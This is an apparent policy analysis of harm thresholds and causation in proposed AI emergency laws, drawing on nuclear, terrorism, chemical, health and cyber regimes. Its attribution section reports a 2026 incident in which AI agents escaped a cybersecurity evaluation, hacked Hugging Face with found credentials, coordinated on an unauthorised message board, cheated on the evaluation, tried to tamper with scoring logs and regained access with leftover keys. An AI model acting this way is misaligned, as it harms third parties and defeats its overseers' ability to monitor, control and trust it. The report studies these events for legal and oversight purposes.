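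The right figure depends partly on the other safeguards in the law. The AEGIS Act combines a high threshold with a judge's approval in advance, so a mistaken shutdown is unlikely but a missed emergency is fairly likely. The Kill Switch Act combines a low threshold with review only after the order, which has the opposite effect. A bill could use the lower figures and require a judge's approval for a full shutdown, while letting officials impose a brief, partial restriction on their own. Accidents like Amazon's would still meet the threshold, but officials couldn't respond with a full shutdown unless a judge agreed.

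## How other fields define an emergency

Legislators have written thresholds for deaths and damage into other laws for decades, and real events have tested a few of them. The two best-documented cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Neither event received the legal status that many people expected, partly because of a numerical threshold in each case.

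The table compares six regimes. All of them use their thresholds to require reports or to settle who pays for damage.

| Regime | Main threshold | What it sets off | Who decides | Time allowed | Inflation adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (US, nuclear) | Substantial radiation beyond the site, plus substantial injury or damage, such as $5 million in losses | Easier lawsuits for victims | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A deadline that the Commission can extend | None since 1968 |
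| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (US) | An act of terrorism with insured losses above $5 million | Federal help with insurers' losses | Treasury Secretary | No limit | None since 2002 |
| Seveso III Directive (EU, chemicals) | One death, or €500,000 in damage outside the site, among others | A report to the European Commission | National government | One year | None since 1996 |
| Chemical Safety Board rule (US) | One death, one hospital admission or $1 million in property damage | A report and possibly an investigation | Owner or operator of the plant | Eight hours | None |
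| International Health Regulations | "Yes" to two of four questions | A report to the World Health Organization (WHO), which may declare an emergency | National government, then WHO's director-general | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to report | No sum to adjust |
| NIS2 Directive (EU, cyber) | Severe disruption or considerable damage, actual or possible | A report to national authorities | The affected company | 24 hours for a first warning | None for the €500,000 figure that applies to some digital companies |

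### Three Mile Island

The Price-Anderson Act governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", people who sue no longer have to prove negligence, and they have more time to bring a claim. The NRC's *Determination* (1980) on Three Mile Island explains that they must still prove the size of their loss and that the accident caused it.

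The NRC must find both that a substantial amount of radiation reached the area outside the plant and that substantial harm has resulted or probably will. For the whole body, the radiation threshold is a dose of 20 rem, which is more than 30 times what an average American receives in a year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criterion II* (1968) gives three alternative tests for harm:

- Within 30 days, five or more people outside the plant die or go into hospital with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material.
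- One person suffers at least $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people each suffer $5,000 or more in damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

The last test is unusual because it considers how widely the harm has spread. If 200 households each lost $5,000, the harm would qualify even though the total would be only $1 million. The main AI bills have no equivalent, so small losses that a model caused to many people would have to reach the same total as a large loss to a single company.

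The accident on 28 March 1979 badly damaged the reactor but released little radiation. In July, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced that it would decide whether the accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. A staff panel examined the data, held a hearing in Harrisburg at which seven people spoke, and reported on 31 December. The NRC's *Determination of Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (1980), an order issued in March 1980, extended the commissioners' deadline. On 16 April, nearly 13 months after the accident, they announced that it had not been an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

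Public exposure clearly fell short of the radiation threshold. The most exposed member of the public probably received about 75 millirem, less than 1 per cent of the threshold. The panel also considered a hypothetical person who constantly moved to the spot with the most radiation, and even that person's doses would have been at most a quarter of the threshold.

The NRC made no finding on the harm test because the accident had already not met the radiation test. Local people and businesses were claiming for mental suffering, lower property values and lost trade, and the NRC thought only long litigation could establish those amounts. It also doubted that Congress had meant to count losses that radiation did not cause.

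Two decades later, Travers (2000), in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, reported that victims had received more than $70 million, mostly for the costs of evacuation. This is more than 14 times the $5 million threshold, and the regulation expressly counts financial loss from appropriate protective measures. The accident therefore probably met the harm test, and only the requirement to meet both tests kept it from qualifying. California's SB 53 can exclude a disaster in the same way, because it combines its casualty and damage figures with a list of causes.

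The NRC's decision did not delay the emergency response. Within days of the accident, Pennsylvania's governor had advised some people near the plant to leave, and he did not need an NRC finding to do so. Travers explains that officials base evacuation decisions on much lower radiation levels because they aim to prevent exposure. The compensation rule is deliberately not based on those levels, since they include a large margin of safety.

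The NRC's power to close a reactor doesn't depend on a casualty or damage figure either. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty, although nobody had been hurt. The nuclear threshold most like those in AI bills is a rule about compensation. A shutdown order, the nearest nuclear equivalent of an emergency order on AI, can be based on conduct alone. This is a good argument against requiring a large number of deaths before a government may restrict an AI system.

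### The Boston Marathon bombing

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers largely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from a terrorist attack. The Treasury Secretary must first certify the attack. According to *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the attack must be a violent or dangerous act intended to coerce the public or the government, and must cause more than $5 million in insured losses. Even after certification, the government pays an insurer only if total insured losses exceed $200 million and the insurer has paid a deductible.

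The two bombs at the Boston Marathon in April 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260 (Insurance Journal, 2023), but the relevant losses fell well short of the $5 million floor. The GAO puts them at $2.1 million, and Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing* puts them at about $2.5 million. The floor is based on insurance claims, and an attack on a crowd in the street can cause terrible injuries without costing property insurers very much.

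In September 2014, 17 months after the Boston Marathon bombing, Insurance Journal's *Treasury Hasn’t Determined Boston Bombing Was ‘Act of Terrorism’ Under TRIA* (2014) reported that the Treasury had still not decided whether the attack was an "act of terrorism" under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), and that the law set no deadline for deciding. The Treasury had reviewed the attack internally, but its procedures did not require it to tell anyone.

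This silence caused problems because private insurance policies relied on the government's decision. WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, reported that an insurer had refused a $9,000 claim because the Treasury had not certified the attack. The policyholder then cancelled his terrorism cover. Businesses without terrorism cover worried that certification could invalidate their claims, because ordinary policies often exclude terrorism, according to Insurance Journal's *Boston Bombing Lesson* (2015).

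Something similar could happen with AI if insurers began to exclude losses from a "covered incident". The Secretary of Homeland Security's finding under the AI Kill Switch Act would then affect thousands of contracts between companies with no connection to the developer. A small business might lose its insurance payment because officials had rightly used that term to justify a sensible order. Legislators could prevent this by stating that the finding has no effect on private contracts.

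Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that the Treasury has still never certified an act of terrorism. Congress is reconsidering the rules. As introduced in January, the U.S. Congress' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would have raised the floor to $25 million. The House passed a version in June with a floor of $10 million from 2029, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). The Senate passed its own bill on 28 September. Rosanes (2026) notes in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that the two versions differ on key thresholds, so the chambers still had to agree on a text.

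The January bill would also have required the Treasury to announce a review within 30 days of starting it. The Secretary's power to certify the act would have lapsed if not used within 90 days of the announcement. Once a review was announced, insurers would have known when to expect an answer, but an official could have avoided a difficult decision by waiting. The bill also set no deadline for starting the review. Britain's system is faster. The GAO reports that the UK Treasury has 21 days from a formal request to decide, which the government extended from 10 to give the police time to investigate.

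### Chemical accidents

*Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) sets out the EU's current rules on chemical accidents. It is known as Seveso III, after the Italian town where a factory released a cloud containing dioxin in 1976. Governments must report an accident to the European Commission if it has any one of a long list of consequences. These include one death, or a 24-hour hospital stay for one person outside the plant or six people inside it. Property damage also counts if it reaches €2 million inside the plant or €500,000 outside it.

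The directive also measures disruption by multiplying the number of people affected by the number of hours. An evacuation lasting more than two hours counts if the result is at least 500, so moving 200 people out of their homes for three hours would qualify. The equivalent threshold for losing water, electricity, gas or telephone service is 1,000. Legislators could use the same measure for AI. If a faulty agent cut off a town's electricity, officials could estimate the number of people and hours on the same day, long before anyone knew the financial cost.

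This European Union directive uses the phrase "loss of control" when describing dangerous substances that a process might generate if it went wrong. The phrase refers to a physical process that has exceeded its limits, so nobody has to determine intent to apply it.

These thresholds are low because meeting them has few consequences. The government has up to a year to send the Commission a report, which the Commission uses to help prevent similar accidents. Governments should also report near misses of particular technical interest. Separately, the directive requires national authorities to prohibit a plant from operating if its measures for preventing major accidents are seriously deficient, even if no accident has happened.

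The US Chemical Safety Board has a similar reporting rule but a much shorter deadline. The owner or operator of a plant must report an accidental release into the air within eight hours if it causes a death, an injury that requires admission to hospital, or at least $1 million in property damage. The Board can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot close the plant. Congress told the Board in 1990 to issue a reporting rule, but the Board did not do so until 2020, after a court ordered it to.

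The eight-hour deadline can be met with a damage figure because the rule requires only an estimate. The NRC's trouble with Three Mile Island arose largely from claims that a court would have to value. An emergency law could also rely on early estimates if it specified whose estimate counts.

### Disease outbreaks and cyber incidents

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country and contain few numerical thresholds. A government that detects an outbreak must answer four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must report the outbreak to WHO. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require a report.

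WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency after hearing from a committee of experts. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated response. The declaration allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations, which governments do not have to follow and which expire after three months unless WHO renews them.

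This system has a mixed record. In July 2022, WHO declared an emergency over mpox when the outbreak had reached 75 countries and caused more than 16,000 cases but only five deaths. Any of the death thresholds in the American AI bills would have prevented that declaration. But in 2014, WHO didn't declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. An independent panel later called the delay unjustifiable. A rule that forced a decision after 50 deaths would have been much better in that case.

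Expert judgement therefore allows early action but does not guarantee it. One solution would be to let officials act at any time under a broad standard, but require them to make a public decision once harm reached a set level. No major American AI bill uses a harm threshold this way.

The EU's NIS2 Directive covers cyber incidents at companies in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. Under the directive, an incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to other people. The company must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the incident, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later.

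In 2024 the European Commission added more precise rules for cloud providers and some other digital companies. They must report an incident if it could cost them more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of their annual turnover, whichever is lower, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover below €10 million. They must also report a successful and apparently malicious intrusion if it could cause severe disruption. For example, a cloud provider would have to report that a hacker had gained control of its main systems, even if staff removed the hacker before anything failed.

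The phrase "capable of causing" solves much of the timing problem, but it is vague. Almost any intrusion into an important system could cause severe disruption if the intruder were skilful and staff made several mistakes. That vagueness is acceptable in a reporting law, but an emergency order would need a closer link between the incident and the harm, such as evidence that the intruder already had the access needed to cause it.

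The Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011 used thresholds to determine which kinds of event were serious enough to include. It was a planning exercise, so meeting a threshold did not trigger any action. The threshold was $1 billion for cyberattacks on data and $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and wildfires also needed $100 million in direct economic losses. A single death was enough for a dam failure or a cyberattack with physical effects.

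The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same $100 million figure, but its drafters do not appear to have taken it from the assessment, which would be a poor authority for it. The assessment was meant to compare dangers that might justify national preparation, and it set different levels for different hazards. Its purpose did not require deciding whether an official should be able to shut down a business.

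### Why legislators use numbers

A numerical threshold makes it easier for people to predict what the government will do. Three Mile Island is fairly good evidence for this. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had published the radiation levels in 1968, so anyone with the measurements could have guessed the result long before April 1980. The Boston case shows that a number alone is not enough. Insurers knew the threshold was $5 million, but they did not know the total losses or whether the Treasury was considering the case. The GAO recommended that the Treasury announce when it was considering a review, and the Treasury agreed.

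Numerical thresholds also limit what officials can do. President Obama called the Boston bombing an act of terror the day after it happened, and the public would probably have supported certification, but the Treasury Secretary had no power to certify an attack with losses below $5 million. The lack of certification protected businesses whose ordinary policies excluded terrorism. An AI law would need a similar limit in case a president wanted to punish a developer after an embarrassing but minor incident.

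But a minimum number stops officials from acting on small events without requiring them to act on large ones. Even if the losses in Boston had reached $50 million, the Treasury could have delayed indefinitely.

The other common argument for numbers is that they make decisions easier to review. They do help outsiders check the government's reasoning, but both American laws bar courts from reviewing the decision. The NRC explained that Congress barred court review in the nuclear case partly to speed up the decision. GAO auditors could still explain the Boston outcome by comparing $2.1 million with $5 million. They would have found it much harder to assess a judgement about whether the bombers intended to coerce the government.

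### What the numbers cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. The NRC took about nine months to reach a decision after opening its inquiry, even though the radiation question had a clear answer. That delay was acceptable because the decision affected only lawsuits, which would take years anyway, but a similar delay would make an emergency order useless.

A fixed threshold is harder to set when harm grows quickly. In January 2020, WHO's experts could not agree on whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency, and the director-general declared one a week later. Reported deaths rose from 17 to 170 during that week. A threshold of 50 deaths would have been too high at the start of the week and far too low to be useful by the end, so the rate of growth is a better guide than the total for this kind of danger.

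People also argue about how to estimate harm. Lawyers for the residents near Three Mile Island asked the NRC to imagine a child at the plant's boundary who stayed downwind for the whole 43 days in which radioactive iodine was escaping. They argued that the child's thyroid would have received enough radiation to meet the test. The NRC refused because no child could have been there. But its own staff had already imagined an adult who moved to the worst spot at every moment, so the two sides disagreed about which unrealistic assumptions were reasonable.

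The NRC treated its figures as a guide, allowing for some measurement error, and said that a realistic calculation in the right range would be enough. It also warned that unlimited discretion would defeat the purpose of having criteria. AI laws could adopt the same approach. If three reasonable estimates of the damage from a model are $90 million, $110 million and $150 million, an official should not have to prove which is correct before acting.

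Inflation has eroded the dollar thresholds in the older laws. When the Atomic Energy Commission set the $5 million threshold in the nuclear regulation in 1968, it was worth more than $45 million in today's money. The $5 million threshold for terrorism insurance was worth about $9 million in today's money in 2002, so the House's proposed increase to $10 million in 2029 would roughly restore its original value.

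Legislators and regulators are slow to correct this, even when they review the rules. Congress renewed the terrorism programme four times between 2005 and 2019 without changing the floor. In 1985 the NRC proposed changes to its nuclear criteria, including lowering the radiation threshold from 20 rem to 5. In 2000 its staff recommended keeping the old criteria, arguing that Congress had meant the rule for exceptional events. The NRC agreed that October and rejected a petition that Public Citizen had filed 21 years earlier, according to the group's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000).

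The Price-Anderson Act requires the NRC to adjust for inflation the maximum amount that reactor owners must contribute after a major accident. An AI law could easily require the same adjustment for its damage figure. Otherwise, the figure may stay the same until a disaster prompts legislators to reconsider it.

### Limits of the comparison

The NRC had much better evidence than an official investigating an AI incident would usually have. Its staff could calculate how much radiation had left the reactor and compare the result with readings from instruments around the plant. Both methods showed doses well below the thresholds. No similar instrument exists for AI, and a model that had tried to hide its actions might have altered the developer's logs.

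A nuclear plant also has a physical boundary. The NRC's panel had to decide exactly where the site ended, but the possible boundaries near the plant were less than 100 feet apart. The panel could also determine when the accident ended, because releases had returned to normal levels by 9 May 1979. Any later release above the legal limits would be a separate incident.

If somebody steals a model's weights, copies could run in 20 countries and do damage for years after the developer has fixed the original fault. Officials would have to decide whether this was one incident or many. If 100 copies each caused $2 million in losses, together they would exceed the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, but no single copy would come close. The old thresholds offer little help because they were written for a single explosion or leak.

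Infectious disease is a closer comparison, since viruses also copy themselves and cross borders. Probably for that reason, the international rules for outbreaks use spread and surprise as criteria rather than total deaths. But scientists can often identify a virus from a patient's sample within days, and they can recognise the same virus in another country. A copied AI model may be harder to track, because whoever copies it can modify it, run it privately and give it a different name.

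Public health officials and chemical regulators have also seen enough outbreaks and accidents to check whether their rules work, while AI officials have only a few serious incidents to learn from. The two American regimes with the most similar thresholds offer little practical experience either, because the NRC has never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence and the Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism.

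## Attributing harm to an AI system

A harm threshold is useful only if somebody can connect the deaths or losses to a particular AI system. Officials have to use computer records to work out which model attacked a company, and the best records may belong to a developer that has not yet realised its model was involved.

Attribution involves four separate questions, and officials may be able to answer one of them long before the next.

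| Question | Most useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Was an AI system involved? | Activity logs showing thousands of actions at machine speed, leftover agent software | The victim |
| Which model was it, and whose? | Account records, passwords and server names that match on both sides | The developer, the victim, and any company whose services the agent used |
| Did its conduct cause the harm? | The victim's forensic data, plus medical, repair or financial records | The victim |
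| Did a person direct it? | Prompts, model telemetry, the agent's written reasoning | The developer or operator, or the user's own computer |

The last question often has no clear answer. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a 2026 case in which investigators recovered an attacker's agent logs. The human attacker seems to have left much of the planning and technical work to the agent. The attacker's criminal intent is clear here, but the agent may have chosen many of the individual steps itself.

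### Tracing the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems, is the best-documented example so far of tracing harm to an AI system. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face concluded from more than 17,000 logged events that an autonomous agent system had run the intrusion from start to finish. But it did not know which model was responsible, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

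Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but staff did not at first connect it to the attack. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

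OpenAI linked the attack to its agents nine days after they first compromised Hugging Face's production systems, seven days after the attack ended, and four days after Hugging Face announced it. Making the link depended on comparing records that the two companies held separately. It might have taken much longer if Hugging Face had kept poor logs or OpenAI had been less willing to share what it found.

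OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to agents in an evaluation, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. Staff took the service offline, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

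The parties disagree about how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that OpenAI claims to have learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's own account, its monitoring tool raised the alarm and OpenAI then informed Hugging Face. A court may have to decide between these versions, because they suggest very different things about how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents.

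*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller timeline of the attack. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that the agent had used, and matched them with its own platform logs. OpenAI attributed most of the attack to a research model that it never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that it was testing with reduced safeguards. OpenAI could also identify which model's agent had read ten protected rows of one dataset, which Hugging Face probably could not have worked out from its own logs.

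OpenAI then asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

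Their evidence was strongest on the fourth question. In a summary, Greenblatt writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the evaluation. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, including by trying to tamper with logs. The agents' messages and written reasoning are good evidence that no human attacker was giving them orders. They also show that the agents did not all behave alike, since one decided that another was acting maliciously and refused to take part.

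### Twelve deaths in a hospital

Identifying the model does not prove that it caused the harm. Suppose a hospital has told the AI agent that maintains its computers never to restart a server at night, but one night the agent does. An updated server would have been running again in two minutes, but the hospital had not installed an important update, so the server crashes and the medication records disappear. Staff take six hours to switch to a backup, which they should have done within one. Twelve patients die because they receive the wrong drug or none.

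The usual starting point in law is "but for" causation, under which conduct causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Without the restart there would have been no outage, so the agent caused all 12 deaths. The missing update also caused all 12, for the same reason. If four of the patients would have died even in a one-hour outage, the slow response caused the other eight deaths. These add up to 32 deaths, although only 12 people died, because but-for causation identifies the contributors without dividing the blame among them.

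The AI Kill Switch Act requires that the technology's unintended conduct "causes" at least 10 deaths. That probably means but-for causation. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court interpreted a law that lengthened a drug dealer's sentence if a death "results from" the drug. The buyer had taken several drugs, and experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The Court held that this evidence was not enough, and observed that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a looser test. But *Burrage* was a criminal case, and a court might defer more to officials in an emergency.

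Even so, the agent's restart would probably meet the Act's threshold. The developer would argue that the hospital's delay was a separate cause and that only the four deaths in the first hour should count. Courts sometimes hold that a later event breaks the chain of causation, but usually only when that event was hard to foresee, and slow responses to computer failures are common.

A small change in the medical evidence could matter more. If doctors concluded that three of the patients would have died that night anyway, the total would fall to nine and DHS could not rely on the harm limb. DHS could still argue that the agent had disobeyed an instruction in a high-stakes setting, a ground that requires no deaths.

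California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use the looser phrase "materially contribute" without defining it. A California court might start from the state's ordinary test in injury cases, under which something counts as a cause if it was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one.

The phrase matters when several causes overlap and nobody can separate them. Suppose the server had already crashed because of the missing update, and the agent's clumsy repair attempt lengthened the outage from 320 minutes to 360. Nobody can show that any particular patient died because of the extra 40 minutes, so the but-for test fails. But the agent caused 11 per cent of the outage, which a court could reasonably call a material contribution.

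The EU's definition of a serious incident covers harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", so it would include harm from a restart that led to a missing record and then a missed dose. One death is enough, so the definition would be met whether the agent had caused nine deaths or 12. A company must also report a death once it suspects that a high-risk system was responsible, even if it has not yet proved the link.

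The table applies only the causal part of each test, on the assumption that the European incident rules cover the agent. It leaves out the other conditions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Twelve deaths from an honest mistake would not meet those conditions.

| Test | Agent's restart starts the outage | Same, but three patients would have died anyway | Agent adds 40 minutes to an existing outage |
|---|---|---|---|
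| But for | Met for 12 deaths | Met for nine deaths | Not provable |
| Kill Switch Act: "causes" at least 10 deaths | Probably met | Not met | Probably not met |
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act: "materially contribute" | Met | Met | Arguable |
| EU: "directly or indirectly" leads to one death | Met | Met | Arguable, but suspicion is enough for a report |

### Harm involving other software

The U.S. House's July draft of the FRONTIER Act excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. This may look like a large loophole, because nearly all harm from AI involves other software, including the ordinary programs that carry out an agent's commands.

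The exclusion changes very little, because the definition of catastrophic risk already requires a material contribution. A developer could not rely on the exclusion by showing that a hospital's server was out of date. It would apply if, for example, criminals shut down a hospital with conventional malware and used a frontier model only to correct the spelling in their ransom note.

Attribution is harder when the programs around the model turn a sensible answer into a dangerous action. Suppose the model recommends restarting one server and a faulty program restarts all 200. The model's advice was a but-for cause of the outage, but most people would blame the program. The model's developer would have a good argument that the model made no material contribution, but would need a record of what the model recommended to prove it.

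The bill's wording is also inconsistent. The main definition covers harm to which the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model will contribute, while the exclusion depends on whether the model itself contributed. If a developer deployed a model with very weak security and thieves used it for something trivial in a much larger attack, it might be unclear whether the exclusion applied. Using the same subject in both places would remove the doubt.

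### What counts as a single incident

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count deaths and damage only if they arise from a "single incident", but neither defines where one incident ends and another begins. The Kill Switch Act omits the phrase and refers to "conduct" that causes 10 deaths. "Conduct" could mean one action or a pattern of behaviour, but the Act's definition begins with "an occurrence", which suggests a single event.

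Deaths linked to chatbots are the hardest harms to attribute. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT while hiding serious risks. The complaint refers to two shootings, according to Action News Jax. Causation is likely to be a central dispute, because a person who dies by suicide may have been ill for years, and someone who commits a shooting has made their own decision.

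But suppose courts eventually found that the same fault in one model had contributed to 60 deaths over two years. In ordinary English, these would more naturally be called separate incidents, because the people died in different places, at different times and after different conversations. The argument for calling them a single incident is that one fault contributed to all the deaths, and the developer could have corrected it once. Applying the FRONTIER Act would also be difficult, because the bill lists murder and assault, and encouraging a suicide is usually a different crime.

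Insurers have long argued about this kind of question. After the 2001 World Trade Center attack, the leaseholder could claim about $3.5 billion for each "occurrence", and it disagreed with its insurers about whether two planes meant one occurrence or two. In 2004, juries decided differently for different insurers, largely because of the policy wording. One form treated all losses from a single cause, or from a series of similar causes, as one occurrence. Under that wording, the 60 deaths would probably count as one occurrence.

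Legislators should hesitate before copying it into an emergency power. A model with 200 million users that contributed to one death for every 20 million of them would reach the Kill Switch Act's figure of 10. Such a fault needs correcting, but a national shutdown order is an odd way to do it when the harm has built up slowly and many people rely on the model. The case for an order is much stronger if a new version has just been released and deaths are rising every week. A reasonable compromise would be to combine harms when they result from the same identified fault and occur within a fixed period, such as 90 days.

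The attack on Hugging Face shows that even the length of an incident can be disputed. California's complaint describes an attack of about two and a half days, while Hugging Face reconstructed actions over about four and a half days, starting on 9 July. The outside investigators examined 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although the report by Wijk and colleagues gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI treats its agents' activity on Hugging Face's site in May as a separate matter. Each choice may be defensible, but an official should set the boundaries of an incident, because a developer that sets them can keep the total below a threshold.

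### Copied models, groups of agents and delayed harm

Investigators lose the most useful evidence when an attacker runs an open-weight model on private computers. If Hugging Face's attacker had done this, no developer would have had account records or telemetry, and there would probably have been no match on 20 July. Investigators would have had to find the attacker's machine. They can sometimes guess the model from the style of its output, but this is weak evidence, especially if someone has modified the model.

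It can also be unclear who the developer is. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used for a model's original training as well as for later modifications. A small company that made a few changes to a very large open-weight model might therefore have a frontier model of its own. The original developer could still have contributed to the harm, because the bill's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

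When several agents are involved, the but-for test can find that none of them caused the harm. In July 2026, one OpenAI agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them for the other agents to use. If another agent would have found them an hour later, the first agent's discovery made no difference to the outcome, and the same may be true of every other agent in the group. It therefore makes sense to treat agents from the same developer as one system when they work together.

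This does not help when the agents come from different companies. Suppose two banks use trading agents built on rival models. Each agent reacts to the other's sales by selling more, and together they cause a market crash that neither would have caused alone, so both are but-for causes. A court would have to divide the damages between them, but an official trying to stop the crash could disable either one.

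Delayed harm is hard to attribute mostly because evidence disappears. An agent might write faulty code for a water company in March that doesn't contaminate the water until December. By then the developer may have withdrawn the model and deleted the logs. OpenAI's report describes a mild example of this problem. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of one of OpenAI's systems. The earlier agents had made this second breach possible, although many of them had probably finished their work days before.

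### California's rule on autonomous AI

California bars defendants in AI harm lawsuits from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Governor Newsom signed the bill that created it, AB 316, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) explains that she introduced the bill partly because of cases in which AI had allegedly encouraged children to harm themselves.

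Baker Botts calls the law's prohibition "narrow but targeted". Developers can still present evidence that their system did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault, so they are not automatically liable. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

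In the hospital example, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided to restart the server, but it could point to the missing update and the six-hour delay. Because the hospital used the agent, it could not blame the agent's autonomy either if the patients' families sued it.

Autonomy therefore has opposite effects in the two areas of law. If nobody told an agent to do what it did, that helps to establish unintended conduct under the Kill Switch Act, which may give the government the power to act, but it is not a defense in a California court.

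California takes a similar view of autonomy in its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. The state argues that talk of "rogue" AI is a distraction and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This approach makes the case easier to prove, because the state can focus on decisions made by people at OpenAI and doesn't have to establish why an agent did what it did.

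California's claims against OpenAI are for unfair competition, which under state law includes misleading the public, and for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. Neither requires a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state wants monetary damages, but the title of the complaint lists civil penalties, an injunction and an order to remove the danger. Civil penalties punish a violation rather than compensate for a proven loss, as damages do.

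California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total again depends on how incidents are counted. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control were one violation, the penalty for 80 would be at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each customer whom OpenAI misled were a separate violation, the total could be enormous.

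The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, saying the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told NPR it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has tested these claims. But if the state's account is roughly right, a legal power to demand records may produce very little for months, which is too slow for an emergency.

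### Evidence for an order and for damages

In an ordinary damages claim, the injured person has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. An emergency order should depend instead on whether restricting the AI system now would prevent further harm. In the trading example, officials could determine that without knowing which bank was more to blame.

The second of the four questions matters most for an order. On 16 July, Hugging Face had excellent evidence that an AI agent had attacked it, but no government could have used that evidence to order a shutdown because nobody knew which model was responsible. Four days later, the matching credentials, the shared outside account and the server name would surely have been enough to support a short, limited order, though not to calculate anyone's damages.

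A mistake about identity could do a lot of harm. The agents used credentials belonging to innocent people, so an official who relied only on account names might have suspended the victims. Attackers can also plant false clues. Officials should therefore look for at least two independent records that agree, ideally one from the victim and one from the developer.

Officials also need to identify the right versions of a model. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work using the research model's family, but it found another version and shut that down on 29 July. An order that named only one version could leave a nearly identical one running.

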